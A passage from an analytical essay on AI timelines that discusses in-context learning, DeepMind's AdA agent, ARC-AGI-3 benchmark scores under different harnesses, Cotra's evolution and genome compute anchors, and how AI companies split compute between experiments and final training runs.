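The prediction weights each known answer by how similar its $x_i$ is to the new $x$. Attention does nearly the same thing, since it adds up stored values weighted by their similarity to the current token. So one simplified attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent, and further layers can perform more. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the prediction for $x = 3$ is 3 after one step and 4.5 after two, moving toward the correct answer of 6.

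In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained small transformers on such problems and found that the simplest ones came very close to this solution. But gradient descent works much less well as a general account of how transformers learn in context. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues found that larger transformers behave more like methods that solve a linear problem exactly than like a few gradient steps. These experiments also trained networks only on linear problems, and training on text doesn't necessarily produce gradient descent just because attention can implement it.

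In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi tested whether a real language model learns from the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. The order of the examples affected the model's answers, whereas a gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result in any order. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks. A model fitting the examples by gradient descent would have learned the wrong labels. On those tasks, the models seem to have used the examples mostly to recognise what was being asked.

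In-context learning is therefore probably a mixture of copying, recognition and some fitting to new data, in proportions that depend on the model and the task. Text-labelling tasks hardly distinguish between these. A game with unfamiliar rules is a better test, because a model can't succeed at it by recognition alone.

### AdA

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the RL² approach at a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world, which it sees from a first-person view. Each task has a goal and hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The agent gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, and keeps its memory when the world resets between them.

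The team generated a pool of 25 billion tasks, and an automatic curriculum chose those at the edge of the agent's ability, much as POET discards courses that are too hard or too easy. AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. If each step is one of its observations, that is about 420 years of play.

With its weights frozen, AdA improved over successive attempts on more than 80% of the new tasks the team generated. On 30 tasks the team designed by hand, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as human players' did. It typically tried different combinations of objects, found one that worked, and repeated it more quickly.

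People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations were extremely rare in its training. AdA did better than people on a few tasks that probably required difficult movements. Some players reported that the game lagged, which may have lowered human scores.

A plain recurrent network of the same size, like those used in 2016, couldn't adapt in this world, but one with attention could. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also gave better results than training on a pool of 200 million, especially for larger models.

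AdA was the first strong answer to Cotra's complaint that nobody had trained a model to learn complicated things quickly. But it learned for only minutes rather than hours, and its input always included the goal. The world it learned in was also built from the same parts as its training environments.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, also leaves players to work out the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. An AI model receives little instruction beyond "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

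Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is easy and introduces the basic action. Later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that fails gets nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

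Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games. The human figure $h$ is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes those who gave up.

| Model | Conditions | Score on unpublished games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At release | 0.50% |
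| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | At release | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tested later | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tested later | 0.18% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for Astra come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both by ARC Prize. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

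This difference matters so much because a model with fixed weights has nowhere else to store what it learns. Discarding its reasoning after each move is similar to resetting part of the hidden state in RL² between pulls. OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

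Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers have objected that the higher score depends on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. The Standard score is the fairer way to compare companies. The Provider Adapter seems to allow a closer comparison with people, who can also remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies memory but no advice about the games.

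The early scores probably understated what models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people were no longer more efficient. Its preview version had scored 0.40% on the unpublished grid games. The text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial logic exactly, and public games are easier than unpublished ones, but the result suggests that some of the rise from under 1% reflects better handling of the format rather than better learning.

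### Whether this passes Cotra's test

Under the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learns more efficiently than people.

But the measure counts only actions, and a model can reason for any length of time before each one. The people had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they used, which encouraged them to try things quickly. The computation for Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, or $340 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Astra uses experience of the game efficiently, which is what Cotra's argument was about, but it costs more per game than people do.

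The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also much shorter than the ones Cotra had in mind, which take people several hours to learn. The median successful attempt by a person took 8.1 minutes, just over the few minutes she had excluded as too easy. But unlike most video games, these come without instructions. Astra has convincingly passed a short version of the test.

Learning a job or a field of research takes months, and success over eight minutes is little evidence of the ability to do that. ARC Prize adds that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Astra's weights also don't change when it learns something in a game.

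It is also unclear how much Astra had practised. A company can train a model on huge numbers of similar games, which leaves the model less to learn during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for matching numbers to colours, although its instructions never mentioned it. To guard against this, the unpublished games use mostly different mechanics from the 25 public ones. The precaution is necessary because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a July score of 100% on the public games, by an agent that builds and tests its own working model of each game.

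In the two-loop picture, practice on similar games is legitimate because providing it is the function of the outer loop. DeepMind openly trained AdA on billions of related tasks, and people come to a new game with an evolved grasp of objects and space as well as years of play. But practice affects how far the result extends. If Astra's training included millions of grid puzzles, its success shows that meta-training works for grid puzzles, and Astra may fail elsewhere, as AdA failed with tools.

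The results weaken Cotra's main empirical objection to the genome anchor, which was that meta-learning had achieved so little. They support her broader idea that slow training can produce a fast learner. But the scores don't show whether a genome's worth of parameters would be enough.

AdA is the better evidence on size. Its 353 million parameters are fewer than the genome's 750 million bytes. If we take the middle of each range for the number and length of attempts, it trained on about 150 million episodes, or less than one per parameter. That is close to the low number Cotra assumed for the genome anchor in her video game test, and about 80 times below what her formula for ordinary networks would give. The comparison is rough, because each episode contained many separate training signals and a smaller trained agent guided AdA's early learning. AdA was also an ordinary network in a small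 world. It didn't expand a compact set of parameters into a brain-sized model, a step Cotra doubted anyone could program. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many parameters Astra has, so Astra's success could equally come from an ordinary network with hundreds or thousands of times as many as the genome anchor allows.

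## How compute divides between the outer search and the inner training

The forecasts disagree about how much slow training it would take to produce a fast learner with general intelligence. When each outer-loop evaluation lasts a year or more of experience, Byrnes and Cotra's estimates of the compute per evaluation are within about a factor of six of each other. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how many such evaluations the search needs.

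### How much computation evolution used

The highest total comes from Cotra's evolution anchor. It assumes that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as all nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP per second each} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from the rest of complex-celled life. That is nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.

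Cotra bases both the number of animals and the computation each performs per second on nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any time. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes that a nematode performs about 10,000 FLOP per second. Together, the worms perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The seven billion people alive when she wrote add nearly as much, about 7 × 10²⁴. But there were very few people for most of history, while tiny animals have probably always been numerous, so she treats the average ancestor as roughly a nematode.

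Cotra says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other, and she gives a wide range for the result. The figure in her report is 10⁴¹, although Scott Alexander's 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten gives it as 10⁴⁵.

### How many evaluations each forecast implies

In the last column of this table, Byrnes's number of runs is his direct guess. The other numbers are Cotra's median total divided by the compute for one evaluation.

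| Forecast | Total FLOP | What one evaluation is | FLOP per evaluation | Implied evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's repeated training runs | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | One lifetime of training | 10²⁴ | 10 to 100 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10³³ | An episode of about 5.5 subjective years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | An episode of about one subjective year | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
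| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | The compute of one human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ equivalents |

The compute per evaluation varies about sixfold, while the number of evaluations varies by up to sixteen orders of magnitude.

Cotra's three neural network hypotheses all assume roughly 10¹⁴ data points but differ in the length of each evaluation. A typical data point lasts 32 seconds in the short-horizon version, about nine hours in the medium-horizon version and a year in the long-horizon version.

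The figure for evolution expresses its compute in human lifetimes. The actual number of animals was far larger, and each used far less computation than a human does in a lifetime. If the average ancestor lived for about twelve days, or 10⁶ seconds, then about 10³¹ animals lived and each performed about 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Most of those animals were not ancestors of humans, but their lineages were also part of the search. Someone rerunning evolution wouldn't know in advance which lineage would produce human intelligence, so they couldn't simulate only that one. Someone could still argue for leaving the other lineages out, which would lower the total enormously.

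### What could make the search cheaper

Natural selection did nothing to save computation. As Cotra points out, population size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Fitness is also a noisy score, because a flood can kill an animal regardless of how well it hunts.

A simple calculation shows how expensive the noise is. Suppose animals leave two surviving offspring on average, with a variance of 2 due to chance, and a mutation raises the average by 1%, or 0.02 offspring. A search that compares $n$ carriers with $n$ other animals needs this difference to be about twice its standard error:

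$$0.02 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2+2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 40{,}000$$

If the random variation in test scores had a tenth of the standard deviation, 400 animals per group would be enough. Less noisy scores would therefore also allow smaller populations. Shrinking the population without improving the score is less promising, because chance would then outweigh many small improvements.

Gradients could save even more compute. A search that uses only scores has to vary each number separately to estimate the full gradient, which takes about 750 million evaluations for a genome of 750 million numbers. Backpropagation calculates the gradient with a few times the compute of one evaluation. The real saving would be smaller, since evolution can make progress without the full gradient. Gradients also become unreliable over long inner runs, like those used to train VeLO.

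Researchers might also shorten the evaluations. Besides the methods described earlier, Cotra suggests that an agent may only need to act at the start of a long episode. The environment could then run without the agent until the results are clear, which she expects to take much less computation. Some jobs also divide naturally into short cases. A venture capitalist, for example, assesses one new company after another, and much of law and medicine is similar. Cotra expected these methods to require a lot of infrastructure and experience, so she thought they were more likely to reduce the effective horizon to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

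A search can also test candidates on small models. If a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data, training it takes a hundredth of the compute, so a hundred such trials use as much as one full-sized run. This works only if the results hold for larger models, and in the search that produced the Lion optimizer, they often didn't.

Cotra thinks that improving on natural selection would be fairly easy, but she didn't lower the evolution anchor to reflect this, partly because lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon neural network hypothesis. That would be odd, because the evolution anchor is supposed to describe a world in which our search methods are worse than SGD. She also suspected that she had left out some of evolution's computation, and called her decision "an easy fudge" to make up for it. Her figure of 10⁴¹ is therefore neither a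 strict maximum nor her best estimate of the computation an efficient imitation of evolution would need.

### What could make it more expensive

The evolution anchor includes the computation done by nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. An animal's brain responds to food, predators and weather, so a program that reran evolution would have to simulate these too. The environment takes negligible compute when a model learns from text, but for evolution the amount depends on how detailed the simulation has to be.

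Suppose the environment used as much computation as the animals, 10²⁵ FLOP per second. The Earth has about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of surface, so each square metre would get 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. A square ten metres across would get 2 × 10¹², which is less than a modern graphics card provides but could still support a fairly detailed virtual landscape.

The required compute looks much higher if the simulation has to represent what each worm touches and smells. The same budget divided among 10²¹ worms gives each one only 10,000 FLOP per second. Giving each worm 10¹¹ FLOP per second instead would raise the total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence, so simulating the environment could add a negligible amount of compute or many orders of magnitude.

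Cotra mentions other possible omissions. Cells processed information before true neurons evolved, and simulating the DNA of early animals with only a few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

Using human evolution as evidence also raises a statistical problem. If only one in a thousand planets like Earth ever produced intelligent life, rerunning evolution would take a thousand attempts on average to succeed, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP. We couldn't discover this from our own history, because every observer lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that was.

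Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this observation selection effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They looked for features of evolutionary history that the effect doesn't guarantee. For example, octopuses and crows evolved strong problem-solving abilities independently of primates. Human observers could have existed on a planet without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals are evidence that evolution can produce such abilities fairly easily. They are weaker evidence about the later step to human intelligence, and about anything that all these animals inherited from a common ancestor.

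The timing of evolution provides another clue. If intelligence required several very unlikely steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would tend to be spread across the whole habitable period. Nervous systems appeared within roughly the last 600 million of the Earth's 4.5 billion years, which leaves room for only a few such steps since then. So some of the difficulty could lie in producing complex cells, which AI developers don't need to do.

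Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection loses some or all of its force, depending on a philosophical dispute about what people should infer from their own existence. On one view, our existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers, so it favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily and cancels the selection effect. On other views, the selection effect remains, and only evidence such as octopus intelligence and the timing of evolutionary steps can reduce it.

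Cotra gives a 10% probability that 2020 methods would require more compute than the evolution anchor predicts. She says 25% would be defensible, but she can't see how someone would defend 50% or more. A strong selection effect is a good reason to favor the higher end of that range, but it would matter little to anyone who expects researchers to find a learner without anything like an evolutionary search.

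### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's whole method because he thinks evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one used is a poor guide to the amount the other will need. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also expected a paradigm shift that nobody could model as steady improvement in algorithms. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a trend in available resources wouldn't have explained the difference.

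Cotra's own evidence supports part of this. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP, which is about as much compute as evolution used in a hundredth of a second, by her estimate. AlphaStar plays StarCraft at a professional level, but if evolution's compute were a good guide to what training can achieve, it would only be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish.

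Cotra instead concludes from the example that if engineers have matched some evolved abilities with vastly less computation than evolution used, evolution's total is probably more than enough for the rest. She gives about a 90% probability that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would work. Holden Karnofsky's summary of her report, *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the evolution analysis "very conservative" because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection.

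This is a good reply if 10⁴¹ is a rough upper limit, and it doesn't require evolution and engineering to work the same way. It doesn't justify using 10⁴¹ as an estimate of what developers will need. Even as a limit, the figure depends on the selection effect being weak and on the environment taking little compute to simulate.

Alexander replies that the predicted paradigm shift had not occurred by 2026. Larger models and longer training have mostly brought predictable improvements. The biggest surprise was that models do better when they spend more computation on reasoning before they answer, but he doesn't think this was a large enough change to count as a new paradigm. He does give Yudkowsky credit for a simpler argument that AGI would probably arrive before 2050, because either deep learning would work sooner than Cotra expected or people would look for something better and find it. So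 far, deep learning has done better than she expected.

### How AI companies divide their compute

In Byrnes's comparison, engineers are the outer loop and the final training run is the inner loop, so the compute engineers use for experiments is part of the outer search. Epoch AI has estimated how companies divide their spending between experiments and final training runs.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column is total R&D compute spending divided by spending on final training runs.

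| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Total per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The Chinese companies published their total spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used, chip utilization and chip rental prices. The results are rough. For example, MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is very uncertain.

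OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last three months of 2024. The documents listed training and research separately, but Epoch AI combined them because nobody outside the company knew how it distinguished the two. For the largest training run, GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

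These shares measure money rather than computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments or after a failed job, but engineers keep them as busy as possible during a final run, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The rest of the spending also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release, so not all of it is outer search.

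Still, experiments take a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, one reason is that researchers have to test whether a new algorithm keeps working as they scale it up, which often requires large runs. This limits how much compute they can save by testing on small models.

A company can also do less outer search by copying what other companies have found. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders can learn from published research, rumours and the behaviour of the best models, so they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction because it spent a larger share on final runs. Anthropic says MiniMax also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Evolution allows much less copying, because animals generally can't take useful genes from other species.

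The money available for both loops has grown quickly. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. It also describes a period when the supply of compute grew faster than the size of training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. By the outlet's estimate, at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The article doesn't separate experiments from final runs, so it can't show whether the 2024 pattern has continued.

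Compute divides very differently if pretraining corresponds to evolution, as Zador and Karpathy suggest. Most of the final training run then belongs to the outer loop, along with the experiments, and the inner loop is what a model learns in context while people use it. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in that half-year, and only part of that involved learning.

### Training runs measured in human lifetimes

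The largest training runs now use far more computation than Cotra's estimate for one human lifetime. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, and the last two columns are calculated from them using 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime and 10²⁵ FLOP for each second of evolution.

| Model | Training compute | Human lifetimes | Seconds of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 | 3.4 |
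| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 50 |

Epoch AI calls its training compute figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. In July 2026, it listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but there may be larger ones, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used.

Grok 4's final run alone took five times as much computation as Byrnes's highest estimate for a hundred complete runs. As with PaLM, this doesn't refute him, because companies don't have the brain-like algorithm he had in mind. But they now have enough computing power to try a hundred lifetimes of training.

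If Grok 4's run was also a tenth of its developer's R&D compute, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be enough for about 3,000 of the genome anchor's multi-year episodes, but the anchor requires two billion. No company has come close to running the kind of search Cotra's lifetime-length hypotheses describe. The abilities of current models therefore came from much shorter training episodes, human design and the knowledge in human text.

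### How the 2020 forecasts fared

Karnofsky summarises Cotra's 2020 forecast as a probability of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. It is too early to judge the forecast against what happens. Alexander calls her central date about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts. There is already enough data to check some of the numbers she used in her calculation.

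Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to assess Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model. The most important number is the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is 10.7-fold a year, with the amount of computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

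To see how much this matters, suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, Alexander's description of the distance involved. With a yearly growth factor $r$, this takes:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln 10^{12}}{\ln r}$$

The answer is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030, from Davidson's own date of 2043.

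Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the falling price of computation fairly well. She went wrong mainly on algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 44 times less computation. The compute required had halved about every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 68% a year.

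Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can yet do. Her reasoning was sensible, but she adjusted in the wrong direction. Threefold yearly growth in efficiency halves the required compute about every seven and a half months. Alexander explains that progress looks slow on easy tasks because researchers have already found the simple improvements, and that AlexNet's task had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this part of the forecast.

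If people are the outer loop, that loop produces better algorithms. The largest error in the 2020 forecast was therefore about how quickly researchers would improve their algorithms. Uncertainty about how many lifetimes evolution needed had much less influence on the forecast date.

If the required compute is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by about five years at 3.6-fold annual growth and three years at 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the model's estimates. But errors in the required compute have such a small effect only while this rapid growth continues. A forecast that depended on reaching evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be much more sensitive to when the growth stopped.

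Alexander also argues that recent models rule out Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, because AGI hasn't arrived even though the evaluation organisation METR has found that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. Here he confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the effective horizon length of its training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now complete tasks that take people hours, which is some evidence that short-horizon training goes further than it would under Cotra's longer-horizon hypotheses.

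Some early critics of Cotra's model questioned its forecast for algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist observed that the seemingly complicated model depended on only a few numbers, and said this forecast was one that deserved little trust. He worried mainly about whether computing hardware would keep improving, which has mattered less so far. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for rates that could vary and change over time.

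### How newer models represent the outer loop

Cotra's calculation does not count experimental compute separately. It estimates the FLOP needed for one training run and lowers that requirement at a fixed rate as algorithms improve. That rate implicitly includes the effects of researchers, their experiments and the compute they use.

Davidson's model allows for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. The AI Futures Project's more recent timelines model represents the outer loop more directly, with progress in algorithms depending on compute for experiments, the labour of writing and running them, and skill in choosing which to run. Unlike the table above, it doesn't count evaluations, because experiments vary in size and people learn more from each one than a single score.

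Counting the compute used for experiments changes what a forecast implies about automated research. If the final run takes a tenth of a company's R&D compute, the rest is enough for nine more runs of that size, or 900 runs on models a tenth as large. An AI system that writes code a hundred times faster than a person doesn't increase either number. It can speed up the outer loop only by choosing better experiments, learning more from small ones, wasting less compute or helping the company get more chips.
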